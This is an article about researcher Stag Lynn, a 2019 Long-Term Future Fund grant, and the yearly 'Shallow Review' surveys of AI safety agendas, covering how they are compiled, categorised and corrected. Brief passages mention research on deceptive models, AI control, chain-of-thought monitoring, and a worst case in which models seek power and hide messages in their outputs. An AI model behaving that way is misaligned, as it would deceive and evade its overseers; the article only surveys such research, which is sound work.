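# Stag Lynn and the "Shallow Review" Surveys of AI Alignment and Safety Research

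## Who Stag Lynn is, and the 2019 grant

Stag Lynn is an independent researcher and a co-author of the "shallow reviews", yearly surveys of who is working on what in technical AI safety. The authors define AI safety as work that aims to keep very capable AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) explains that they call the surveys shallow because they spend little time on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects.

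Much of this research is never published in a journal. Researchers post it on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community (people who study how to reason better, many of whom worry about AI), or on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Independent alignment researchers work on it without a position at a university, company or institute, and usually live on short grants.

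The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants of that kind. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and it supports work on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2019 a few fund managers chose the grants and published their reasons, sometimes at length. The latest survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), still lists the fund as a backer of several kinds of tests on AI models.

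Little public information about Lynn is available, and much of it comes from people who knew them. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report (2019), Lynn placed near the top in several Latvian and European olympiads while in high school and won a gold medal at the 2015 Latvian Olympiad in Mathematics. Lynn and two other people in Latvia tried to start a national effective altruism group and got as far as a website in Latvian.

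The rest of Lynn's early record mostly involves summer camps. Lynn attended the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a workshop for mathematically talented students, as a student in 2016 and worked on its staff from 2017 to 2021, according to ESPR's staff page. That page describes Lynn as a researcher into "wacky aspects of human behavior" and doesn't mention AI safety. It also lists Gavin Leech, Lynn's co-author on the reviews, as the camp's lead. ESPR began as a European copy of SPARC, a free ten-day American camp for about 30 students, according to the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* page. SPARC says it teaches estimation, causal inference and AI literacy alongside ordinary maths and science.

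### The August 2019 grant

The LTFF gave Lynn $23,000 in August 2019, out of $415,697 that it split among 13 grantees. (The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) also posted its report on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, with a stated total of $439,197. The smaller figure is the safer one, since it matches the sum of the grants on the fund's own page, while the grants in the forum copy add up to $30,000 less than the total printed under them.)

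The grant was for a year of building technical skills so that Lynn could become more useful to AI safety. Lynn named programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory, and also planned to meet people working on existential risk and help out at the summer camps. Lynn might also take up two projects during the year.

One was to get certificates of impact working. Roughly, someone who has done useful charitable work issues a certificate for it, and funders who value the work can buy the certificate afterwards, like a share. The price shows what funders think the work was worth, and if several people did the work, they have to agree on how much of the certificate each of them holds. Lynn hoped this would help funders with different values coordinate and make it easier to see who had contributed what to a successful project.

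The other was to work as an unpaid personal assistant to someone in effective altruism who was busy enough to need the help and productive enough for the saved hours to matter.

Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended the grant, thought Lynn would do more to reduce existential risk by spending the year developing skills and getting to know the effective altruism community than by finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. Zhu called Lynn smart, productive and altruistic, with a record of useful work. Zhu acknowledged not knowing which projects Lynn would pursue but thought a very valuable result likely, since something like impact certificates needs a person who has technical skill and gets things done.

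Zhu gives a short argument for a fairly strong conclusion. Most of it concerns Lynn's qualities, but a talented person is usually well placed to benefit from a degree or a job too. Zhu needed to show that the unstructured year was better for Lynn than either of those, and the write-up contains more assertion than argument on that point.

Zhu also had a personal tie to Lynn, who was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for them when the fund made the grant. The arrangement lasted about a month and a half. At the time, the fund's managers recorded such ties in their voting spreadsheet and decided together whether the person concerned should withdraw. In Lynn's case, they disclosed the tie and added an assessment by a second manager, Oliver Habryka.

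Habryka had met Lynn and thought well of their capacity for independent strategic thinking. He also cited Lynn's very strong results in mathematical olympiads, because he considers olympiad success "one of the best predictors we have" of who will make intellectual progress on the core problems of AI safety. Lynn had also improved two camps, ESPR and SPARC, by helping them find and select strong participants and suggesting changes that gave students more room to think for themselves. Habryka rated the camps among the most cost-effective ways of drawing excellent people into work on the long-term future, so he saw Lynn's work there as evidence of good judgment about projects.

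The second reason seems stronger because it concerns things Lynn had done and whose results other people could see. The olympiad argument is harder to accept. An olympiad problem comes ready-made, has a known answer and takes an hour or two, whereas much of the difficulty in alignment research lies in deciding what the problem is. Olympiad results may still be the best predictor a fund has for someone aged about twenty, but that could be because it has few others. Habryka also already knew Lynn, so his note is a second opinion but not an independent one.

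### Funding people before projects

Some other grants in the round, like Lynn's, paid for a person's development at least as much as for a result. The fund gave $10,000 to Joar Skalse to learn machine learning and $30,000 to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel for independent thinking about AI safety using rather abstract mathematics.

There is a decent argument for doing this in a young field. A detailed plan is worth little if the research it belongs to may be gone in two years, and alignment research had that problem. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which Leech and Lynn published in 2023, opens with the complaint that there is no shared picture of what researchers have abandoned or renamed, and why. A capable person can move on when a plan fails. And $23,000 is not much for a year of someone's time, so a funder can afford to be wrong fairly often.

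It is hard to tell when a funder was wrong to make a grant for building skills, because such a grant has no clear test of failure, as a grant to produce a dataset does if no dataset appears. Selection is also a problem, because a funder that bets on people tends to choose people it has met. Zhu wrote up four grants in that round and declared a personal tie in three of them. Only Lynn's write-up included a second manager's assessment.

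A reader on the EA Forum raised a version of this worry at the time. The commenter looked over the independent AI safety research grants of April and August 2019 and found that most of the grantees had little or no presence online, with Alex Turner and David Manheim the only clear exceptions. The commenter would have picked people who wrote interesting things about AI safety on LessWrong, such as John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes and Evan Hubinger, and asked why the fund was choosing so differently.

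Habryka answered that he shared that preference, but that few people of that kind had applied. Some of the grantees had come to the fund through Zhu, who had networked widely among people interested in alignment. One of the writers on the commenter's list supported Habryka's account, saying they had applied only once, without much effort, and knew hardly any researchers who could act as references. Another participant pointed out that most alignment researchers post little on the forums, so not posting there is weak evidence about anyone.

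In other words, the fund was not turning away many well-known forum writers. But the reply does little to resolve the worry about selection. If personal contact brings in applicants and references help them through, then people who do good work in public but know nobody are at a disadvantage, as the writer without references had described. Lynn, by contrast, had strong references and a small public output. Lynn has posted fewer than twenty comments on LessWrong, under the name Stag. Most are about reasoning and human behaviour, and several of the others are replies to readers of the 2024 review.

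The best attempt to find out whether bets like these paid off is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, in which Nuño Sempere checked in 2021 what had become of the fund's earlier grants. It covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, but not Lynn's grant, which came in the next round. Sempere kept the method deliberately quick, searching briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then judging how the grant had gone compared with what one could have expected. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five further grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

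| Outcome, as Sempere judged it | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they accounted for about 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this intuitively disappointing but said it might be about right for a fund that makes risky bets hoping for a few large wins. The success rate depends heavily on how one treats the six grants with very little information, which also received more money than any other group. Excluding them, 11 of 17 grants succeeded, or 65%. Counting them as failures brings the rate back to 48%.

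Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information as a bad sign, but followed up on some of these grants and found that a number of them had produced something that the grantee had not published or that was hard to find. This is a reason to hesitate before calling a grant with no visible results, including Lynn's, a failure. It also means that a fund can learn little from its own grants unless it asks the grantees what they produced. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done a study like this one.

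Sempere also observed that grantees who had already done the thing they applied to do seemed to fare much better. Robert Miles, for example, already had a YouTube channel about AI alignment when the fund gave him $39,000 to make more videos, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. This favours requiring people to show first that they can do something and paying them for it later, though such a rule excludes anyone who can't afford to work for free. Lynn was a mixed case by that standard, because they had a real record at the summer camps, but the fund's report gives no earlier work in theoretical neuroscience or game theory, and the year was supposed to be for learning such subjects.

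All this makes the 2019 grant look like a reasonable gamble on a small sum, made on grounds that an outsider could not have checked. At least one similar gamble in the same round had a visible result, though this is a single, favourable case. The 2024 review lists Gietelink Oldenziel among the people behind developmental interpretability, which studies how abilities form inside a model during training. Lynn's first review came out four years after the grant, and a survey of the field was not among the projects in the 2019 write-up. The funded year may well have helped prepare Lynn for the review, but it would be a stretch to credit the fund with the reviews.

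### Whose names are on the reviews

The first review appeared on LessWrong on 27 November 2023 under two names, technicalities (Leech's username) and Stag. They posted appendices the same day. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* followed on 29 December 2024 under five names, in this order: technicalities, Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordinne and Dr. David Mathers. The 2025 edition came out on 17 December 2025, and McAleese's LessWrong page lists nine names for it, with Lynn's fifth.

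Lynn and Leech are the only names given here for the 2023 edition, and the bylines show both from the first edition through the third. Leech also founded Arb, the research consultancy that ran the 2025 edition as one of its projects, and his CV lists an annual review of AI safety from 2023 onwards.

It is harder to say how much of the text Lynn wrote. A byline shows that someone took part and put their name to the result. The order of names might reflect how much each person did, but a drop from second place to fifth could mean a smaller role or a bigger team. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research says the team divided about 70 agendas (lines of research with a common aim or method) among its members, but gives no breakdown by person. At roughly two hours an entry, that comes to some 140 hours of work, excluding link collection and editing. An equal share would have been about 16 hours each,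 though nothing suggests that the shares were equal.

The opinions are a little easier to attribute. In the 2023 text, the "I" who gives personal judgments is mostly Leech, who adds his first name in brackets in one passage. The 2024 editorial switches between "we" and "I", so readers can't tell which of five people holds an opinion such as "I don't trust benchmarks much". By 2025 the editorial had grown into a separate essay, which the team calls Gavin's. It would be a mistake to quote any of these passages as Lynn's view just because Lynn is in the byline.

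In the comments under the 2024 review, Lynn answered readers' corrections and changed entries in response. These comments are direct evidence that Lynn did editorial work on at least one edition, but they are not evidence of who first drafted the entries. Impact certificates would have required the authors to settle that sort of question among themselves.

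## What the reviews include and how they sort it

Leech and Lynn say they wrote *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* because knowing where money and people are already going in AI safety helps in deciding where they should go. They thought the existing maps of the field were mostly too old to help with this, and those maps had also served other purposes.

The most thorough were the yearly reviews written for donors from 2016 to 2021 by an EA Forum user called Larks. Larks assessed each organisation's research for the year and compared it with the organisation's budget, somewhat as a stock analyst assesses companies. Larks later explained that they stopped because the work had become painful and it was never clear how many people it helped.

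In 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote an overview of what everyone in technical alignment was doing, mainly to explain the thinking behind each approach. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a more abstract map the same year. She separated the parts an aligned system needs (the right goal to train it on, and a system that actually adopts that goal) from research that makes those parts easier to get right, such as work on understanding how models work internally. Her map is a good way to think about the field, but it doesn't list who works in it.

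Leech and Lynn made an index that gives each agenda a short entry with names, links and rough numbers. A lone researcher gets the same kind of entry as a team at a large company. The index is too long to read through, and they expected people to search it, or to copy the list and cut it down. It should help someone who wants to know what became of an idea they heard about at a conference, or roughly how many people are working on something. It gives a donor choosing between two agendas much less help than Larks tried to give.

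### What counts as a live agenda

The 2023 edition included an agenda if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. He said the list was probably a couple of months behind because he doesn't go to parties. Requiring only one person let in many tiny projects, though the requirement that Leech had heard of them was harder to meet.

He had wanted to cover only alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including tests of what models can do, which may make AI safer without giving any model better goals. So he widened the scope to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

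He still left out governance and advocacy, secret work, and research by academics and ordinary labs that don't describe their work as alignment. He said he skipped governance because it gets attention by its nature. This seems a weak reason, since a map of where effort is going should include the areas that attract a lot of it. He gave a better reason in the comments, where he said the post was already unmanageable without policy, political economy and ideology.

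Later editions kept the exclusion. The 2025 edition also omits misuse, AI rights, general capability tests and secure data centres. Arb Research counts restraint on AI capabilities as part of AI safety but says it ignores most of that work. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how many people work on risks from AI.

Research also has to be fairly well formed to be included. According to technicalities and colleagues, treating the agenda as the unit leaves out exploratory work, meaning anything without a manifesto. The 2025 team tried to include early-stage ideas but admits that it mostly found work on problems one can already write a paper about.

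The reviews put dead agendas in an appendix called the "graveyard", though many of those in the 2023 graveyard had only been renamed. It lists debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human to judge, with a note that people now call it something else. It also lists iterated amplification, a plan for using AI helpers to build stronger and stronger overseers. One reader asked why iterated amplification was missing, and Leech replied that it was there under its initials.

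From 2024 the reviews sensibly listed agendas known to be inactive separately from those that had merely published nothing that year. In 2024 the second list included Anthropic's plan to make models reason in readable English so that people could check the reasoning. By 2025 much the same idea had an entry with 17 papers and posts under it. Debate had also come back, with its own heading.

The graveyard can still mislead. In 2024 it listed "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out to build an automated alignment researcher. A reader asked whether the team was gone too, since press reports said that OpenAI had dissolved it and that its leaders had left. The reply was that other people were still pursuing the agenda. The reports and the reply could both be true, but the graveyard entry recorded only the loss of the name.

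### How the search widened

A review that includes only projects its authors know about will favour the places where they spend their time. A commenter raised this objection under the 2023 review, citing 16 university projects on safe learning systems that it had left out. The US National Science Foundation had just funded them with grants of $250,000 to $800,000 each. The commenter thought that picking out a few projects already familiar to LessWrong readers was "just reinforcing the bubble".

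Leech looked at the list and said only one researcher on it, Sharon Li, seemed to be doing anything relevant to AGI, though he was happy to be corrected. The commenter replied that the line between present-day safety and AGI safety is disputed, and that most of the abstracts looked relevant. They added that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, was a partner in the programme and helped judge the proposals, so it was unlikely to have backed many irrelevant ones.

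It is hard to settle who was right about the individual projects, but the commenter partly won. The 2024 edition lists the programme, describes it as roughly classical safety engineering applied to AI, and credits it with $18 million in grants that year. But all the projects share one entry under "miscellaneous", while some independent researchers have their own entries. The 2025 edition has no heading for the programme.

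The authors also changed how they searched. In 2024 they started from the previous year's list, then went through machine learning conferences and arXiv, where researchers post papers before (or instead of) publishing them in a journal. They collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by readers' votes and novelty. They still chose what to include by whether it seemed relevant to them, or by "vibes", as they put it.

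The 2025 search was much more systematic. Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a rival term some academics prefer) in its title or abstract. The team added all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts tagged AI, several people's lists of links and a year of Twitter. This produced about 3,300 candidates. A language model made a cautious first selection, but it had systematic gaps, so people reviewed and reclassified the results by hand.

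The finished review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research attributes the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field. The search must account for most of it, because Arb puts the field's growth at around 20% a year on the same page, which would have raised the count from 300 to only 360. Link counts from the three editions therefore badly overstate the growth of AI safety.

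A keyword search also misses people who use different terms. Another commenter in 2023 claimed that most of the alignment work that will matter is happening under other labels, such as control theory or differential geometry, and that people will only see the connection later. When someone asked for more detail, a third person cited the review's own line about ordinary labs and academics as a tiny sample of what else is out there. That is a reason to think such work exists, but not that it makes up most of the work that will matter. The 2025 search would miss a good deal of it too.

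### Four groups, and a project that fits three of them

The 2023 edition has four main groups.

"Understand existing models" covers research into what trained models do and how. In a typical project, researchers build a test for whether a model has some dangerous ability. "Control the thing" covers ways to change a model's behaviour predictably. In activation engineering, for example, researchers alter the numbers inside a model while it runs to push its answers in a chosen direction.

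"Make AI solve it" covers plans to have AI do some of the safety work, such as OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher. "Theory" covers more abstract research. John Wentworth, for instance, studies whether different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. If they do, we have less reason to worry about whether an AI would know what we mean by love.

Another section covers labs with many different projects, such as Google DeepMind's alignment team, because they don't fit a scheme that sorts by topic.

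These groups follow different principles, so some overlap was inevitable. Two are based on what a researcher does to a model (understand it or control it), "make AI solve it" on who does the research, and "theory" on how abstract the research is. The authors say they assigned each piece of work to one cluster, but activation engineering has two entries, one as a way to understand models and one as a way to control them. Leech warned readers that they probably wouldn't like his division.

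A reader of the EA Forum copy asked where the design of AI systems belonged. Leech said it wasn't a separate approach, because nearly everyone was working on neural networks (the kind of program behind today's language models) and each agenda had its own answers about design. This didn't satisfy the reader, who saw a difference between taking neural networks as given and choosing what to build. As an example, the reader described an agent that would predict the world with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how likely each thing is given the others, and choose its actions with a separate planner that aims for a good enough result instead of the best possible one.

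Leech said this resembled the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to have AI build a detailed model of the world and then verify plans against it. Depending on how ambitious the project was, he would put it under complete solutions to alignment, getting AI to learn what we want, or splitting tasks into smaller pieces. In his scheme those headings belong to "theory", "control the thing" and "make AI solve it", so one project could go into three of the four main groups. The 2024 edition lists work on planners of this kind under "mild optimisation", which covers AI that aims for a good enough result, and this suggests another place for the project.

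Leech doesn't deserve much blame for this. Any scheme will have trouble placing a project that combines several ideas, and readers can still find an oddly placed project by searching the index. Odd placement is a bigger problem for someone who reads only one group and assumes that it contains everything relevant.

### How the groups changed

technicalities and colleagues added a group in 2024 called "safety by design", for attempts to avoid deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This might have been a home for the Bayesian agent, but the group had only one full entry, a project by the company Conjecture to build AI out of programs that people can understand. The authors also noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and took this as a sign that their categories were wrong, or that a tree of categories was.

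The 2025 edition sorts research into a largely new tree of categories. The team had tried automatic sorting but found the results poor. Black-box work studies or changes a model through its inputs and outputs, while white-box work examines the model's internals. "Safety by construction" covers systems whose design is supposed to provide some assurance of safety, and "multi-agent first" covers the interaction of many AIs and people. Evals, or tests of models, had become so numerous that they got their own main section. "Make AI solve it" and "theory" stayed, and the big companies moved to the front.

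Arb Research describes the new agendas as "less charisma-based", meaning that more headings are named after a kind of solution and fewer after a team or its leader. This should make them easier for newcomers to use. The main split, between black-box and white-box work, is still imprecise. The black-box part has a heading for steering, which includes changing a model's internal representations, and one for unlearning, which the team calls a mixture of both approaches. The team says the white-box section isn't conceptually clean either.

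An agenda can also move to a very different group while the research stays much the same. Work on AI whose actions come with a formal proof or guarantee of safety was under "theory" in 2023, "control the thing" in 2024 and "safety by construction" in 2025. Changes in the size of a group are therefore weak evidence of what researchers have moved into or out of.

### Disputes about names and places

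Another commenter on the 2023 review thought scalable oversight was in the wrong group. The review listed it under "make AI solve it" and described it as making it easier for humans to supervise models. The commenter replied that people in the industry use the term for the training problem of how to give a model good feedback when its work is too difficult for people to judge. On that reading, it belongs under "control the thing".

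The commenter seems right about what the term means. But most proposed answers to the problem use AI to help with the judging, so the original placement is defensible if the groups are based on method. The 2024 review kept it there and changed the description to getting AI to help humans supervise models, which at least makes the reason for the placement clear. By 2025 the heading was gone, and the work was spread across several others.

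The same commenter objected more strongly to the review's use of "prosaic alignment". The review used the term for adjusting a model by training on its outputs, as companies do when they reward answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano coined the term to mean the alignment of prosaic AI, meaning AI built with roughly the methods we already have. Nearly everything in the review would count under that definition.

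technicalities and colleagues conceded the point in a footnote the following year and renamed the entry "iterative alignment". Their main reason for the change was a different one, that a category should have a name the people in it would accept. The correction matters to anyone who uses the review to follow older discussions, because a search for Christiano's term in the 2023 edition leads to a much narrower subject than the one he wrote about.

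One commenter made a more radical suggestion, to replace the tree with a grid. One axis would show the system under study: a single AI, a person working with an AI, a group of AIs, a society of people and AIs, or an AI lab. The other would show when the safety work happens, from design through training and use to the slower effects of economics and culture. The commenter thought some of the 20 resulting boxes were severely under-explored.

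Gaps are easier to see in a grid, where they appear as empty boxes, than in a list. Those gaps may be the most useful thing a map could show people deciding what to work on. But the grid would have fitted the review badly, because its rows for society and for labs are largely about the governance questions that Leech had excluded.

The Shallow Reviews still sort entries into a tree, but since 2024 most entries have also had labels for the general approach and for how difficult the researchers expect alignment to be. Readers can use the labels in the spreadsheet to make their own grid.

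### Have the agendas turned over?

Leech wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he got into the field, except when grouped into very vague categories. He suspected that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028.

The first claim, that the field had turned over completely, is too strong even by the evidence in his own review. The field's emphasis had certainly changed a lot, but according to the review's graveyard, debate and iterated amplification had continued under new names, and the entry on reward learning says that people were "still" working on it.

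The second claim can be tested early, since two of the five years had passed by the 2025 edition. The 2023 edition has about 50 entries, not counting the section on labs. A dozen of the headings remain in the 2025 edition under the same or nearly the same name: capability evals, red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults), control, concept-based interpretability, causal abstractions, activation engineering, developmental interpretability, mild optimisation, supervising AIs improving AIs, the learning-theoretic agenda, behaviour alignment theory and natural abstractions. Others appear to continue under new names, although some of these matches are a matter of judgement.

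| 2023 heading | Closest 2025 heading |
|---|---|
| Eliciting model anomalies | Model psychopathology |
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Reverse engineering |
| Prosaic alignment | Iterative alignment |
| Safety scaffolds | Safeguards |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | Chain of thought monitoring |
| Indirect deception monitoring | Lie and deception detectors |
| Social-instinct AGI | Brainlike-AGI safety |
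| Reward learning | Assistance games |
| Open Agency Architecture; provably safe systems | Guaranteed-safe AI |
| ARC Theory | Heuristic explanations |

A little under half of the entries survived for two years in some form. If they kept disappearing at that rate, about seven would be left in 2028. The real figure will probably be higher, because some entries disappeared when the reviews switched to naming headings after methods, and the teams removed may well still be working. An agenda that has already lasted is also more likely than average to last longer.

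The headings that disappeared include cyborgism (human researchers working closely with language models), shard theory, imitation learning, performative prediction and the work on boundaries between agents. Several had only one or two full-time people in 2023, so one person changing jobs could have ended them. But Steve Byrnes's work on social instincts, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and Wentworth's natural abstractions also had about one or two people each, and all three are in the 2025 edition. A small agenda may last if one person is determined to keep working on it.

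Byrnes's case also shows the risk of reading too much into one year's list. His agenda was missing from the 2024 edition when it came out, and the authors put it back after he mentioned this in a comment.

### Towards a live version

Since the first edition, readers have asked for something more up to date than a yearly post. One reader of that edition proposed a wiki where researchers would describe their own work, and another reader in 2024 asked for a public repository where people could correct their entries. The 2025 edition came with a website, a spreadsheet and a repository of its data and code. An author said in the comments that the team was thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual" once they had recovered from writing it.

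*The Guardrail*, a free website unconnected with the reviews, is an example of what can be automated. It collects new arXiv papers every day, uses a language model to filter and tag them, and ranks ten each week for significance and novelty. This is useful for keeping up with papers, but less useful for finding out whether two teams are pursuing the same idea under different names or whether an agenda has ended without an announcement, because that usually requires knowledge of the people involved as well as their papers.

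There was no sign of a live version or a fourth edition by early December 2026, but the last two editions both came out later in December.

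## How to read and check an entry

Timaeus, a research group that works on developmental interpretability, is a good worked example because all three editions cover it. Its entry in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* has nine fields, and most other entries from 2023 have the same nine.

The one-sentence summary helps readers decide whether to read on. For example, Timaeus builds tools to find and interpret phase transitions, which are sudden changes in how a model works as it learns. It draws on statistical physics, developmental biology and singular learning theory, the mathematics of models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour.

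The theory of change is the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to make advanced AI safer. For example, when a structure forms inside a network, it can leave traces that researchers can use to find the structure and learn how it works. They might eventually automate this. They want to catch deceptiveness and other dangerous traits as early as possible, because it may be hopeless to fix a model at the end of training.

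This field deserves the most attention because a reader can look for a missing step without following the mathematics. In the Timaeus entry, the last step is open to question, because a sudden change during training shows that something has formed, but someone still has to recognise it as deceptiveness. The two outputs in the entry are about phase transitions and the mathematics of singular models, not about how to recognise deceptiveness.

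It also matters whose theory an entry gives, because some entries quote the researchers and others give only the reviewers' wording. For the training methods that companies use to improve a model's answers, Leech and Lynn labelled the assumptions "imputed" and admitted they hadn't seen any of the companies state the theory.

The entry then gives four names, the two outputs and three critiques, one by the group itself. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, listed as a researcher, and Joar Skalse, listed as a critic, were both in Lynn's 2019 grant round. The names are there only to help readers find their way. When a commenter asked for more people from a New York University group to be listed, the reply was that a name "isn't meant as an honorific", so a missing name means little.

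The remaining fields give an estimated staff of 10 FTEs (full-time equivalents, so two half-timers count as one), resources of $145,000, and a funder, Manifund, which is a website for funding projects. A line for five "operational criteria" has a question mark after it.

Leech and Lynn took all this from public documents and, where they could, from private correspondence. They warned that nobody, including them, had read all the material, and that the post probably still had more than ten inaccurate claims. They thank Gietelink Oldenziel for comments, so at least one person named in the Timaeus entry had probably seen a draft, though most entries have no such connection.

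### The operational criteria

The five criteria come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. The first three, roughly defined, are trustworthy command (whether a group's leaders can be trusted), closure (whether the group can keep dangerous findings to itself) and operational security (whether it can stop others from stealing them). The other two are commitment to the common good and alignment mindset, the habit of looking for ways a safety plan could fail.

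Leech included the criteria but declined to score anyone, so every entry with the line has the same question mark. He said he meant it as a reminder that "we often know little about each other", not as an insult.

The reminder is fair, but the question mark is a confusing way to give it. Elsewhere in the same entries, a question mark means that the authors had no figure or weren't sure of it, whereas here it means that they never tried to find out. The line also looks odd under a project with one researcher and $33,200, which has hardly any command structure to judge. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues dropped the line, saying that they had made their point and that it was clutter. Removing it was sensible, although the later editions have no field for whether a group can be trusted.

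### What the numbers can't bear

Leech and Lynn offered the staff and money figures as a rough guide to size. The figures can distinguish a team of two from a team of eighty, but they are too rough to add or divide reliably.

The two 2023 entries on activation engineering list about 15 and about 20 FTEs. Both name Alex Turner and Andy Zou, and both list the same outputs. If both estimates are right, the total is between 20, if the larger group includes everyone in the smaller one, and 35, if nobody is in both. The shared names make 35 very unlikely.

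An entry's funding figure can also cover more than the work it describes. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are working against us, has $5.3 million listed under its work on control and the same $5.3 million under its work on detecting anomalies. This is the whole organisation's money for one year, so adding the two entries counts it twice. Dividing it by the 2.5 people in the second entry gives $2.12 million each, which is obviously not the actual spending per person.

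The Timaeus figures have the opposite problem. $145,000 divided by 10 people is $14,500 each, too little to employ researchers for a year. The funding and staff figures probably cover different things. For instance, the $145,000 may include only the grants the authors could find, while the ten people may include some paid by universities or some who had only just joined.

In the 2023 edition, "resources" can mean a yearly income, a grant, a whole organisation's budget or the value of computing power. Reward learning, the study of how AI can learn what people want, is the worst case I know of in the later figures.

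The entry's funding figure was $12,222,246 in 2023 and "more than $1,500" in 2024. The 2023 figure was the 2021 funding of a whole research centre at Berkeley, and the 2024 figure was a minimum total for publicly announced grants, so funding did not actually fall by a factor of about 8,000.

Staff estimates don't form a reliable series either. For the companies' training methods, the reviews give roughly 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. It is much more likely that the reviewers changed their guess than that half the people left.

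The 2025 edition mostly gives ranges, which reflect the uncertainty better, but different entries can still count the same people. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. The ten include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Each wrote something listed among the outputs for "other interpretability", but neither is a full-time interpretability researcher.

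### How errors came to light

Most of the known errors came to light because the people concerned read their own entries. Victor Levoso, who was studying whether certain models learn from experience while they run, appeared in 2023 with $86,000 from a grant-maker called Lightspeed. Levoso commented that no grant had arrived from Lightspeed or anyone else, and that Lightspeed had in fact sent a rejection. (The comment puts the listed sum at 68k, so somebody may have swapped the digits.)

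According to Levoso, Lynn said the figure came from a published list of recommendations. Another commenter had heard that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose software Lightspeed was using, had posted the list too early. Levoso later reported that Lightspeed was promising a grant after all, because the donor Jaan Tallinn had increased the money available. Lightspeed warned that it didn't have the money yet and that the amount could change.

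The entry had reported a recommendation as a payment. The exchange is also slight evidence that Lynn worked on the sourcing of the first edition, which can't be determined from the byline. A later LessWrong copy no longer has the Levoso entry, but the EA Forum copy still lists it with the $86,000 figure. Anyone who takes the figure from the forum copy will repeat an amount that the supposed recipient disputed.

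Several corrections concerned staff numbers. The learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment, was listed at 3 to 6 full-time employees until someone from the project said it had about two, plus another major contributor. For causal foundations, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to study agents, a researcher suggested 4 to 8, depending on how you count PhD students' time. In 2024 Alex Altair's group, which works on the mathematics of agency, asked to be listed at an average of 2 over the year. The authors changed all three entries.

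The causal foundations case suggests that an outsider can rarely estimate a project's size to better than a factor of two, since someone who knew the project could narrow it no further.

Funding is hard to attribute for similar reasons. One researcher explained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not funded a project listed in 2023. The researcher had cut their hours at the institute to do the work, and the LTFF paid for it months later. In 2024 a reader found that the spreadsheet had two rows for the Center for AI Safety with mostly the same data, so even a careful total could have been wrong.

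An entry without a correction may be accurate, or the people in it may never have seen it.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

technicalities and colleagues replaced the operational criteria with three labels.

The first label lists the reviewers' best guess at which "orthodox problems" the agenda might help with if it succeeded. These problems come from a list by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and include "value is fragile and hard to specify" and "superintelligence can fool human supervisors".

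Another label, the research approach, has four main values. Engineering means adjusting a system by looking at its outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms inside the system. The reviewers took these three from the researcher Richard Ngo and added the fourth, maths and philosophy.

The target case, also from Ngo, is how difficult a version of the alignment problem the work is meant for. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and deception is hard to learn. In the worst case, models commonly seek power and hide messages in their outputs. The pessimistic case is between these two. Ngo calls the optimistic case "average", and the 2025 entries use that word, so an entry that changes from "optimistic" to "average" between editions still has the same target case.

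| Timaeus | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Timaeus: developmental interpretability and singular learning theory | Timaeus: developmental interpretability | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability |
| FTEs | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |
| Money | $145,000 | $700,050 | Not given |
| Orthodox problem | No such field | Goals misgeneralise | Goals misgeneralise |
| Approach | No such field | Cognitive | Cognitive |
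| Target case | No such field | Pessimistic | Worst case |

The 2024 funding figure covers announcements over two years. The 2025 heading covers a research area that includes Timaeus, so the wider staff range doesn't show that Timaeus grew. Arb Research stopped collating funding totals in 2025, though many entries still name funders.

The labels can be wrong too. Altair's group objected to one of the orthodox problems listed for it, and said that its target was "definitely not worst-case" but closer to pessimistic. The disagreement arose because someone outside the group had guessed the labels in roughly an hour, not because the group's research had changed.

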